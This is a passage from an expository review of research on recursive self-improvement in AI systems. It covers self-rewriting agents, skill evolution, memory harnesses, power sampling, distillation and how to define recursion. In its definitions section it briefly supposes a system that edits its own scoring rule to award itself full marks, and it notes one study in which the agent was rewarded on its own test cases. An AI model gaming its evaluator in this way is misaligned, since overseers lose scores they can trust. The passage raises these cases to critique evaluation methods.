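Throughout the eight-day run, the outer agent was Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. It rewrote research agents that ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next, but the rewritten agents did none of the rewriting themselves.

Srikanth and colleagues tried that separately, in what they call the ignition test. They started again from the agent accepted at step 47 and ran the outer loop for 50 more steps. That agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the production agent did it in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The runs led by the improved agent approached their final grades after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others, but the researchers consider three runs per agent too few to establish a difference.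 They say a conclusive test would be prohibitively expensive.

The improved agent was therefore about as good at rewriting agents as one that people had spent two years developing. There is no evidence that it was better, which it would need to be for the process to speed up.

### Instructions for writing instructions

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, let the improving procedure change during the run. Their agent follows a written skill. After each failure, the model revises the skill in five steps, and each step has an instruction file of its own:

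- diagnose the failure
- find relevant edits from earlier attempts
- decide how many new versions to try
- propose an edit
- write the edit into the skill and check that the file changed.

After every second round, the software summarises recent edits and their results as a failed task. The model then applies the same five steps to this task, this time rewriting the five instruction files. A frozen 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model carries out every step.

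The software also records the average gain of each skill's edited versions over that skill. It uses this gain and the skill's own accuracy to decide what to edit next. Like the Huxley–Gödel Machine, it can therefore favour a skill with a mediocre score whose descendants do well.

The table gives accuracy on questions about documents (OfficeQA), questions that need web search (SealQA) and household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld).

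| What could change | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; no skill | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Nothing; one hand-written skill | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
| The skill | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| The skill and the five instruction files | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

Rewriting the skill clearly helped on the first two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the further gain in the last row to rewriting the instruction files, but the simpler system was also limited to one new version per round and could not borrow ideas from other lines of edits. On ALFWorld, the two scores match 48 and 49 successes out of 52 tasks, so the gain may be a single task.

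Other results in the paper suggest that scores vary a good deal between runs. The main result came from five rounds of edits with two updates to the instruction files. A run with six rounds and three updates scored 48.94% on OfficeQA, the same as the system that never updated those files. Removing only the instructions for choosing the number of new versions reduced accuracy to 35.58%, far below the simpler system, which always tried one new version.

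When the number of updates to the instruction files was held at three, longer runs scored lower on OfficeQA. Accuracy was 48.94% after six rounds, 41.35% after 12 and 39.84% after 24. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the instruction files becoming outdated between updates. They may be right, but a procedure that was getting better at making improvements should gain from extra rounds. The software also adopts new instruction files without first testing whether they lead to better edits, so their effect can be seen only in the results of later rounds.

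*AEvo* divides the work similarly. One agent proposes solutions, and another reads the records of past attempts and edits the procedure for proposing them. The paper reports a relative gain of 26% over the strongest competing evolutionary method.

### Changing only the memory

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris, a system for long tasks that allows changes to a much smaller part of the harness. The language model, the tools and the improver stay fixed. The improver can edit only four things: the stored skills, the format in which the agent tracks its goals, the rule for when to show the agent a skill, and the checks for whether a goal is complete.

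In one test, a simulated customer wanted to return three items and exchange an e-reader. An ordinary agent got the customer's confirmation but never called the return and exchange tools. With Recuris, both goals stayed marked as pending until each tool returned a receipt.

After a set of failures, the improver selects which of the four parts to repair and writes a patch. A fixed test then compares the old and new memory on the failed task and a small set of other tasks. Yu and colleagues ran this loop three times on customer-service tasks for an online shop and tested the results on 86 tasks not shown to the improver.

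| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Last round tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| B | 54.1% | 64.5% | 64.8% | 57.9% |
| C | 54.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 63.4% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and no run was still improving at the end. In run B, the last version failed because a fault kept the agent from using its memory. The drop in run C is harder to interpret, because two tests of the same memory can differ by about seven points.

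The improved memory also helped models that weren't used to create it. On the full set of shop tasks, Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points and reached 87.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17.8 points and reached 76.1%. Most of the benefit came from keeping track of goals, which added 23.9 points when tested alone. The stored skills alone added 2.0 points, which could be chance.

Yu and colleagues also replaced the improver with one built independently on different software. The resulting memory scored 1.45 points lower than the original improver's, a difference well within chance, and both improvers made similar repairs. Yu and colleagues conclude that the failures that an improver studies determine what it learns. If so, a better improver would add little here, which fits the result of Weco's ignition test.

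The fixed test was weak because it used only 10 to 14 tasks, and on so few tasks an unchanged memory can seem to gain or lose more than ten points. On that evidence, none of the 18 rejected patches was clearly harmful. In another run, a patch only had to repair its target failure, regardless of its effect on other tasks. All three patches accepted in that run improved results on the 86 unseen tasks, by 14.5 to 18 points.

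The loop failed on a set of unrelated command-line tasks, where 13 runs produced no patch that passed the test. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' lack of shared structure, which meant that a repair for one task did not help with the next.

### Skills that nobody tested

Systems like these store much of what they learn as written skills, so it matters whether models can write good ones. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 tasks, including analysing laboratory data and detecting network intrusions. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate of 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. An earlier version of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), found a gain of 16.2 points.

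In the earlier version, skills that models wrote for themselves made little difference, lowering the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. The newer version tested self-written skills on three stronger combinations and found them clearly harmful.

| Model and harness | No skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
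| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Li and colleagues read the records of these attempts and found three causes of the harm. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some contained mistakes stated confidently.

These results do not contradict the gains from MetaSkill-Evolve and Recuris. In SkillsBench, the model writes its skills before attempting the task and keeps them without testing them. The two systems write skills after studying failures, and they score each new version before building on it. *SkillJuror* (2026) lists newer benchmarks and methods for skills that models extract from code, documents or records of earlier attempts. These are closer to how the self-improving systems work.

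SkillsBench also suggests a problem for systems that keep adding skills. Tasks with two or three human-written skills gained 19.0 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1, and very long skills gave almost no benefit. In eight accepted patches, Recuris added 51 skills, revised two and deleted none.

### An evaluator with nothing left to teach

*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that self-rewriting agents that test each change on a fixed benchmark usually slow down or stall once the benchmark can no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones. If two agents both solve all 60 tasks in a test, for example, the test can't show which would do better on harder problems. The Cambridge researchers and their partners at NVIDIA and Flower Labs have developed a method for overcoming this limit.

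Srikanth and colleagues mention research in which the evaluators change along with the agents they score. This can keep the tests hard enough to be useful, but it means scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. A rising score might mean only that the test has become easier. To check whether the agents had improved, researchers would need a separate set of tasks that neither the agents nor the evaluators can influence.

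## How different is changing the controller from changing the weights?

Zelikman and colleagues wrote that STOP fell short of full recursive self-improvement because its language model did not change. How much that matters depends on what new weights can do that a new controller cannot. In theory, both kinds of change can target exactly the same answers, and some experiments with frozen models have matched the results of training. The two differ in how long a gain lasts, how much computation each answer takes, and how easily people can inspect or undo the change.

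### One target, two ways to reach it

Developers often fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually subtract a KL penalty for straying from the base model, the same penalty that led to the reward-tilted distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible result of this training is that distribution, which best-of-n and value-guided decoding approximate with a frozen model. The paper interprets the base model's probabilities as prior beliefs and the scores as new evidence. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a perfectly trained model and a perfect search around the frozen model would both give C 52% of the time, and nobody could tell the two systems apart from their answers alone.

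The equivalence assumes that both systems use the same scores and the same β, that training reaches the best possible outcome for every prompt, and that the search samples from the tilted distribution exactly. Real systems don't meet the last two conditions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training only approaches the ideal as it converges, and that in practice the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. A search such as best-of-20 cannot make any answer more than 20 times as likely as before, whereas training can.

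The equivalence also assumes that scores are available. A search needs an evaluator for every new prompt, but a trained model applies what it learned without one, whether or not what it learned suits the prompt.

### Matching reinforcement learning without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how closely a frozen model could match a trained one with no outside evaluator. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results:

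p_α(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^α

Power sampling raises each answer's base probability p to the power α, so with α = 4, answers that were already likely become far more likely. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that this is a reward-tilted distribution in which the score comes from the model's own log-probability. A reward-tilted distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Setting r = β(α−1)·ln p gives p·p^(α−1), which is p^α.

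Lowering the temperature is similar to power sampling, but not identical. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same answer. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three different answers, each with an overall probability of 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings, giving 0.16 and 0.36, so the model picks the first opening 31% of the time. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of complete answers, giving 0.16 for the first opening's answer and 0.04 for each of the other three, so the model picks the first opening 57% of the time.

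Software cannot sample from this distribution directly either, so Karan and Du use an approximate method called Metropolis–Hastings sampling:

1. The model adds a block of 192 tokens to its answer at a low temperature.
2. The software picks a random point in the answer and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. The software compares the probabilities of the two versions and chooses between them at random, with odds that favour the more probable one.
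4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

On mathematics problems, this method generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as writing one answer. Karan and Du compared it with training the same models on mathematics using GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
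| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

With the Qwen model, power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. The results for Phi are less convincing, because training barely helped that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. A low temperature also accounts for much of power sampling's gain, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen on mathematics.

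In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on harder problems and used a temperature of 0.6 for ordinary sampling. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling raised accuracy on the same mathematics benchmark from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4% with power sampling, so the 8,192-token limit may partly explain why it did not improve accuracy there.

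The same experiment found that training had changed few of the model's choices. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the base model's tokens except at the about 4% of positions where the two models preferred different next tokens, and there they used the trained model's choice. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost matching the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised it to 13.2%.

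These few choices were still hard to find without the trained model. When the software used the base model's top choice at each disagreement after the same first word, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Training had stored information about which choices to make, and sharpening the base model's existing preferences did not recover it.

Talwar and colleagues question whether the power distribution explains the success of power sampling. They examined *Power-SMC* (2026), a version that develops many candidate answers in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's. In one run, the 64 final candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. The results also hardly depended on α. A simple variant of best-of-n, which periodically kept the most probable unfinished answers, achieved most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues then trained a model's weights to match the power distribution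 directly. Training got much closer to the target distribution, but it improved accuracy over low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. Two systems can therefore share an ideal distribution that doesn't explain why either of them works.

### A prompt as a temporary weight change

Another argument for a small difference is that a prompt, which leaves the weights alone, can have the same effect as changing them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning without training*. Language models usually consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context, and a small network then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W.

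Let a be the attention layer's output for one token without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. Now remove the context and add this matrix to W:

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The output is the same as before, because

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ(aᵀa)/‖a‖² = W(a + δ)

The change has rank one, meaning that one column of numbers multiplied by one row produces the whole matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries. Real models have connections that carry information past a layer, and for these the proof also requires a change to the biases. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer network trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the two calculations agreed to about six decimal places. On the same kind of task, the implicit changes resembled those that ordinary fine-tuning would make from the same examples.

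The theorem has important limits. The computer never calculates ΔW while running the model, and the stored weights don't change. ΔW also depends on the token being processed, so in general no single weight change can replace a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues built an approximate replacement by averaging over up to 100 queries. It worked on new queries, but only in a one-layer network on the same simple task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem but leaves applying it to models trained on language for future work.

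The algebra shows that a prompt and a weight change can have the same effect on one step of the calculation, though the prompt's effect lasts only while the prompt is present. Because the algebra holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, it cannot show that a prompt teaches the model anything useful.

### Six practical differences

Even when the answers are the same, changes to the controller and to the weights have different practical consequences.

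| Property | Changing the controller | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Ends with the episode unless the system saves something | Lasts until someone restores the earlier weights |
| Transfer to new tasks | The same procedure can run on a new task but usually has to search again | Can affect any later answer, for better or worse |
| Cost per query | Often several times the cost of one answer | About the cost of one answer, once training is complete |
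| Capacity | Depends on the length of the context and what the frozen model can do with it | Training can adjust millions or billions of numbers |
| Reversibility | Delete or reset the saved parts | Restore an earlier copy; removing one lesson alone is hard |
| Inspectability | People can read prompts, notes and code | People must infer the change from tests of the model |

The difference in compute is the easiest to measure. Karan and Du calculate that power sampling on a set of problems takes about as much compute as one round of GRPO training on a set of the same size, if the training uses eight answers per problem. The trained model then answers new questions with the ordinary amount of compute, while the sampler uses 8.84 times as much on every question. Faster samplers narrow this gap. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduced the running time by a factor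 of up to 12.6 by concentrating rewrites at points where the model was uncertain.

Changing the weights can damage abilities that nobody meant to affect. Phi, for example, became less accurate at programming after training on mathematics. A controller used only for mathematics cannot cause this kind of damage. Training can also make a model's answers less varied. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 67.5% when the base model wrote most of the text and used the trained model's choices.

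The table describes typical cases, but some controllers are exceptions. A small network that sets the temperature is as hard to interpret as any other network, and a harness with thousands of saved notes may be readable in principle but too long for anyone to check.

### Harness changes and weight updates in one system

Most research groups change either the harness or the weights, but *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) changes both. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record of attempts by a second agent, which runs on gpt-oss-120b. It then either rewrites the second agent's harness or starts a training run. On all three tasks, the system changed the harness first, then the weights once progress stalled.

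| Task | First harness | Best harness with frozen weights | After weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges | 13.5% correct | 50.0% correct | 70.1% correct |
| Speeding up code for a graphics chip | about 14,300 μs | 12,483 μs | 1,017 μs |
| Correcting gene-activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Weight updates improved every result, and on the graphics-chip task they made the code 12 times faster. But they came after the harness search and used additional computation. Hebbar and colleagues didn't test weight updates alone or a frozen model with an equal amount of extra search, so we can't tell from the last column which kind of change makes better use of a given amount of computation.

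The 70.1% legal result may also overstate accuracy on new cases, because during training the software rewarded the agent for how well its classification programs did on the test cases themselves. Much of the earlier gain came from a harness that used a conventional text classifier, so part of the system could learn the legal categories while the language model stayed frozen.

Hebbar and colleagues' gene-activity result suggests that a scaffold can provide some of what a model learns through weight updates, contrary to their claim that these updates supply "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil". After training, the model added two lines of code that replaced negative values with zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers, since a cell cannot contain a fraction of a molecule. The harness search never found this step, but now that training has helped to discover it, anyone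 could copy the two lines into the harness and probably keep much of the gain with the original weights.

Updating a model's weights during use is called test-time training. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes the basic idea as treating each test case as its own learning problem. The software trains a model on that case, often starting from an existing one, and uses the trained model to answer it. Because the correct answer is unknown, the training needs another goal, such as reconstructing parts of the input.

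*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single hard problem, such as writing faster code, where an evaluator can score every attempt. Its method, TTT-Discover, needs only one excellent solution, and once it finds one, the trained model is no longer needed. The weight change can therefore be as temporary as a prompt, and the lasting product is a piece of code or a mathematical construction. SIA used the same training objective for the graphics-chip task. This objective weights each attempt by exp(r/β), the factor that appears in the reward-tilted distribution, so a few very good attempts count for much more than many poor ones.

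TTT-Discover improved on an earlier system, ThetaEvolve, with the same model and computing budget. The paper attributes the improvement to its learning objective and search routine. Since ThetaEvolve can also train its model while it searches, this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the weights.

### Cases near the border

Niu and colleagues draw their main line in a different place. Their distinction between updating a stored state and spending computation applies to every part of a system. They write an update as

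φ⁺ = Update(φ; D, F)

Here φ is the writable state, D is the data the system meets during use, and F is any outside feedback. The state can be weights, a prompt or a memory file, so fine-tuning a model and saving a note both count as updates. A method can also combine an update with extra computation. For example, some systems draw many answers, take a vote, and then train the model to agree with the winner.

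The table applies this distinction to cases where "frozen" could mislead. In every row, the model's original weights stay intact.

| Case | What changes during use | Update or computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller network, already trained | Only the settings it chooses | No update; it may direct extra computation |
| Controller network that keeps learning | The network's own weights | Update |
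| Adapter trained during use | Small matrices added to the model's weights | Update |
| Written memory | Text outside the model | Update |
| Temporary cache | A record of the current text | Neither, unless feedback alters it |

A controller network has weights, but it can influence the text only through the settings it controls. Bhardwaj and colleagues' network set only two numbers per token, the temperature and top-p, so whatever it learned about summaries, it could not give the language model a fact the model lacked.

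An adapter has much more influence. The common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model calculates with W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3% of the original 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place the model behaves as if someone had edited W itself, so it makes sense to count this as a weight update. SIA's weight updates were all adapters.

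Written memory lasts as long as an adapter and is much easier to read. But it can affect an answer only when the software puts it into the prompt, where it takes up space and may have no effect.

The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model does not have to recalculate them for every new token. Running the model on the same text again would rebuild the cache, so saving it is essentially equivalent to saving the prompt. Niu and colleagues do not count the cache's ordinary growth as learning, but some newer designs make the distinction less clear. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, the record of earlier text is itself a small model whose weights are trained on each new piece of text as it arrives and serve as temporary memory, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

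### Distilling refinements into the weights

Distillation connects the two kinds of change by training a model to produce directly what a slower procedure produced. Wu and colleagues used it to make the gains of In-Context RSI last. Their method, In-Weight RSI, needs no correct answers. Each update has four steps:

1. The current model writes a solution to a question, a₁, and then a refinement of it, a₂.
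2. The same model, now called the student, writes one short answer from the question alone and another after reading a₁.
3. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, predicts each next token of the student's answers with the help of a better reference. It receives a₁ where the student had only the question, and a₂ where the student had a₁.
4. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

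If S stands for the student's predictions, T for the teacher's, q for the question and D for a measure of the difference between them, training reduces

D(T(q, a₁), S(q)) + D(T(q, a₂), S(q, a₁))

The first term trains the model to answer as if it had already made one attempt. The second trains it to refine as if it had made one more attempt. Wu and colleagues add a third term that passes guidance from a₂ directly to the first answer, with extra weight on tokens where the teacher's prediction changes when it reads a₂ instead of a₁.

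Their compression theorem describes what the first two terms would achieve under ideal conditions. After n rounds, the trained model's first attempt would be as good as the original model's attempt n + 1, and its second as good as attempt 2(n + 1). After ten rounds, one attempt would match eleven of the original model's, and two would match 22. The third term speeds this up.

The theorem assumes that every round matches the distribution of complete solutions perfectly. The actual training matched individual tokens in student answers of up to 1,024 tokens, written without extended reasoning, whereas the tests allowed extended reasoning and up to 38,912 tokens. The theorem also implies that ideal training would bring the model to the accuracy the original would reach after endless refinement, but no higher. If refinement made the original model worse, training on the refinements would also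 make it worse.

Wu and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter for each competition, using that competition's questions without the answers. The table shows average accuracy on the five competitions.

| Model | Before, one attempt | Before, eleven attempts | After, one attempt | After, eleven attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.84% | 39.73% | 41.99% | 50.48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.76% | 64.33% | 61.90% | 69.64% |
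| Qwen3-8B | 60.10% | 66.31% | 64.17% | 72.24% |

After training, the smallest model scored 2.26 points higher with one attempt than it had before training with one attempt and ten refinements. That is a difference of three or four problems out of about 150. For the two larger models, a single attempt after training kept only part of the gain from refinement, 72% at 4B and 66% at 8B.

Combining training with refinement worked best at every size. At 4B, refinement alone added 8.6 points, training alone added 6.1, and both together added 13.9. At 1.7B and 8B, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the two separate gains. Refinement still added between 7.7 and 8.5 points after training, though it should have added less than before if training had only moved its existing benefit into the weights. On the stick-breaking problem, for example, the trained 4B model found the correct answer on its second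 attempt instead of its eleventh.

Part of the benefit depended on taking new reference solutions from the model as it trained. In one comparison with a 4B model, Wu and colleagues took all the reference solutions from the original model instead. After eleven attempts, average accuracy on two competitions was 61.1%, compared with 67.4% when the references came from the improving model. The untrained model reached 63.6% with the same number of attempts, so training on fixed references made it worse at refinement.

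Each model had practised on the questions in its own test, so results on other competitions are a better sign of general improvement. A 4B model trained on AIME 2026 gained an average of 2.4 points on three other competitions, and one trained on HMMT 2026 gained 3.1. Training directly on those competitions' questions raised scores by about 6.2 points in both cases, so about two-fifths to half of the benefit carried over. All the competitions were in mathematics, so transfer to other subjects is untested.

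Training is worthwhile only if people use the model enough afterwards. For AIME 2026, a competition with 30 questions, the 100 updates took about 14 hours on four GPUs and used about 95 million tokens. Each update used about 30,000 tokens per question, mostly for one solution and one refinement. Refinements were roughly half as long as first attempts, so refining an answer ten times would take about 100,000 tokens. By that estimate, the training run used as many tokens as refining the answers to nearly a thousand new questions ten times each.

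Distillation can also start from better information than the model's own attempts. The teacher in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* receives the correct solution, so the method works only on problems with known answers. The method also replaces the teacher with the latest version of the model after every round. With Qwen3-8B, this made average accuracy 35 points higher than with a frozen teacher. Even with the correct solution in its prompt, the frozen teacher assigned a 94.5% probability to stopping at the end of a wrong answer, so it taught the student little about how to recover. Wu and colleagues made progress with a frozen teacher, perhaps because their references kept improving.

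Distillation without known answers can preserve mistakes as well as gains. Wu and colleagues drew 64 answers to each AIME 2026 question from a 4B model before and after training. Before training, the most common answer was wrong on six of the 30 questions. Training corrected two of these, which methods based on voting had mostly failed to do. Yet the most common answer was still correct on only 24 questions, so it must have gone from right to wrong on two others. A bad refinement in a prompt affects one chain of attempts, but these two errors remained in the weights and could recur whenever someone asked the same questions.

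## Should any of this be called recursive self-improvement?

Wu and colleagues call both halves of their method recursive self-improvement, although In-Context RSI has no lasting effect after it answers a question, while In-Weight RSI changes the model. Other researchers would apply the term to only one half or to neither. Some disagree about what these systems can do, but many others agree on the facts and define "recursive", "self" or "improvement" differently.

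### Recursive: a loop, or a loop that changes itself?

In the broadest sense, a process is recursive if its output becomes part of its next input. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the word this way for their decoding controller, because each setting it chooses affects the text it observes before choosing the next. They call this a "recursive dependency" and consider it a core mechanism of self-improving systems, one that works even when the model's capacity is fixed. In-Context RSI is recursive in the same sense on a larger scale, because each solution goes into the prompt for the next.

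There is a practical case for using the term this broadly. Loops around a frozen model and loops that retrain the model both need an evaluator, a rule for what to keep and some protection against drift. Researchers can study those parts much faster when one round takes minutes instead of months. The workshop where Bhardwaj and colleagues presented their controller also used the term broadly. Its description (ICLR, 2026) covers loops that "update weights, rewrite prompts, or adapt controllers", as well as inference-time scaling, which means using more computation for each answer. The organisers sort contributions by what changes inside the system, when it changes, what drives the change, where the system operates and what evidence shows improvement. A loop can do well on all five points even if its procedure for making improvements never changes.

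Feedback from output to input is too common to distinguish recursive self-improvement from other processes. A language model generates each token from the tokens it has already written, and a thermostat switches on the heating and then measures the warmer room. Both would qualify as recursive, but neither gets better at its job. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from In-Context RSI, holds that repeated optimisation counts as recursive self-improvement only if its gains strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains.

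An optimising compiler can improve itself once, but that improvement does not help it make another. The compiler translates source code into a fast program that a machine can run. If engineers run it on its own source code, they get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler produces exactly the same programs as the old one, so running it on the same source code produces the same compiler again.

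Niu and colleagues ask whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. In the notation used earlier, the rule U turns one controller into the next, and the process counts as RSI only if U itself changes, however many rounds it runs. Niu and colleagues therefore call FunSearch and AlphaEvolve direct precursors of RSI, not complete instances. They place STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine further along because those systems keep a modified agent or improver that takes part in the next round. Systems such as Hyperagents and MetaSkill-Evolve are furthest along because they also edit the part that proposes the edits.

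Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, set a stricter condition. Let V be the rule that changes U. Their definition then amounts to a requirement that V must also change, and that the system must use the new V in later rounds. They illustrate this with three versions of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches:

- One version adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting. This changes the controller c.
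- Another changes the rule that selects examples for its training, so that later training includes more corrected cases of missed tests. This changes U.
- Another changes how it revises such selection rules. It used to count failures and propose a single new rule, and now it searches over several candidates. This changes V.

Only the agent that changes V meets their definition. The program Promptbreeder evolves both prompts and the instructions for mutating them, but it narrowly fails to meet the definition because a fixed procedure mutates those instructions.

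A critic can object that the levels never end, because something has to change V, and another rule has to change that one. The usual solution is self-reference. STOP's improver edits its own code, so one short program serves as both U and V and needs no separate rule above it. But STOP still keeps its scoring function, tasks and language model fixed. Every system built so far has some fixed part, so a yes or no answer to "does the procedure change?" usually depends on an unstated decision about which parts belong to the procedure.

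Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended RSI mainly by the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Nearly all the papers they reviewed describe bounded self-refinement. The distinction is useful because people can state in advance what a loop with a fixed standard is meant to achieve and check whether it did, whereas a loop that rewrites its own standard could produce almost any result.

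But the definition combines features that need not occur together. A system could rewrite its whole search procedure and become much better at finding improvements, but Chen and colleagues would still call it bounded if the same test suite judged every version. A system that edited its scoring rule to give itself full marks would have changed its criteria without getting better at anything. A fixed evaluator can also still leave a lot of room for improvement. For example, a proof checker's rules never change, but there will always be more theorems to prove.

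### The same start and the same budget

In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask what an experiment has shown instead of what a loop is. They write about robots, but their comparisons apply to any system that learns. They separate the learner, which does the task, from the learning procedure, which chooses the learner's experience, judges it and applies the updates. The improver, which can be a person, a fixed rule or an AI system, revises the procedure.

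Let L₀ be a particular starting learner, and let J(P) be its score on a protected test after procedure P has trained it within a fixed budget. A revised procedure P′ is an improvement if

J(P′) > J(P)

The revised procedure has to improve the learner more than the original did, from the same starting point and with the same resources. Suppose a learner solves 40% of its tasks and the original procedure raises that to 50%. After several rounds of self-improvement, the learner solves 60%, and the latest procedure raises that to 66%. The 66% is little evidence that the procedure itself improved, because the learner started 20 points higher. To compare the procedures, the experimenters have to run the latest one on the learner that solved 40%. If it raises that learner to 55% with the same resources, the procedure has improved by five points.

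For recursion, Luo and colleagues require two further results. The first, R1, concerns what the improver has learned from earlier repairs. Let I be the improver, K₀ its knowledge before those repairs and K₁ its knowledge after them. Faced with new failures F, it must write better procedures with the new knowledge than without it:

J(I^K₁(F)) > J(I^K₀(F))

For R2, the other result, the improved improver must help produce its own next improvement. Experimenters let it revise itself once with the acquired knowledge and once without. The revision made with the knowledge must outperform both the one made without it and the improver before either revision.

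To continue the example, suppose the improver's procedures raise the 40% learner to 55% without the improver's notes on earlier repairs and to 58% with them. That satisfies R1. The improver then revises itself. If the revision made with the notes leads to 62% and the one made without them leads to 60%, R2 holds as well. If both lead to 62%, the revision helped, but the notes did not contribute to the gain from it.

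Luo and colleagues found no study among the robot studies they reviewed that isolated a gain due to recursion. Some experiments with frozen language models come closer. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench when improved agents made the edits than when the original agent made them all. Luo and colleagues call this type of comparison a fixed-improver control. A gain over it is evidence that revising the improver helps, but it does not show what the improver learned that helped.

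Weco's ignition test was less direct because it compared the improved agent with one built by engineers. A test for recursion should compare the agent with its predecessor, but Weco did not put the original agent in charge of any runs in the ignition test. The improved agent may be better at making improvements than the original and still only match the engineers' agent.

A rising score cannot replace these comparisons, because an improver that never changes can also produce one. If it adds two points in every round, the score rises by 20 points in ten rounds. Shrinking gains do not rule recursion out either, because the remaining problems may be getting harder. If three rounds add five, four and three points, the original improver might have added only five, three and one.

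These standards are demanding because each comparison needs several complete runs of the improvement process. They are also harder to apply to some systems. Experimenters can easily withhold a file of notes, but Luo and colleagues say the control for R2 needs its own design when the improver's knowledge is in its weights. A system that has not met the standards may therefore not have been tested.

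Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, allow for this by grading the mechanism separately from its benefit. Their scale has four levels:

- L0: the system adapts during a task, and a reset erases the change.
- L1: the system keeps something that helps with later tasks.
- L2: the system revises part of its own improvement process, keeps the revision and uses it.
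- L3: the revised process produces larger gains than the old one from the same start, with the same resources and independent tests.

At L2 a system has the machinery of recursion, whether or not the machinery does any good.

### Which self?

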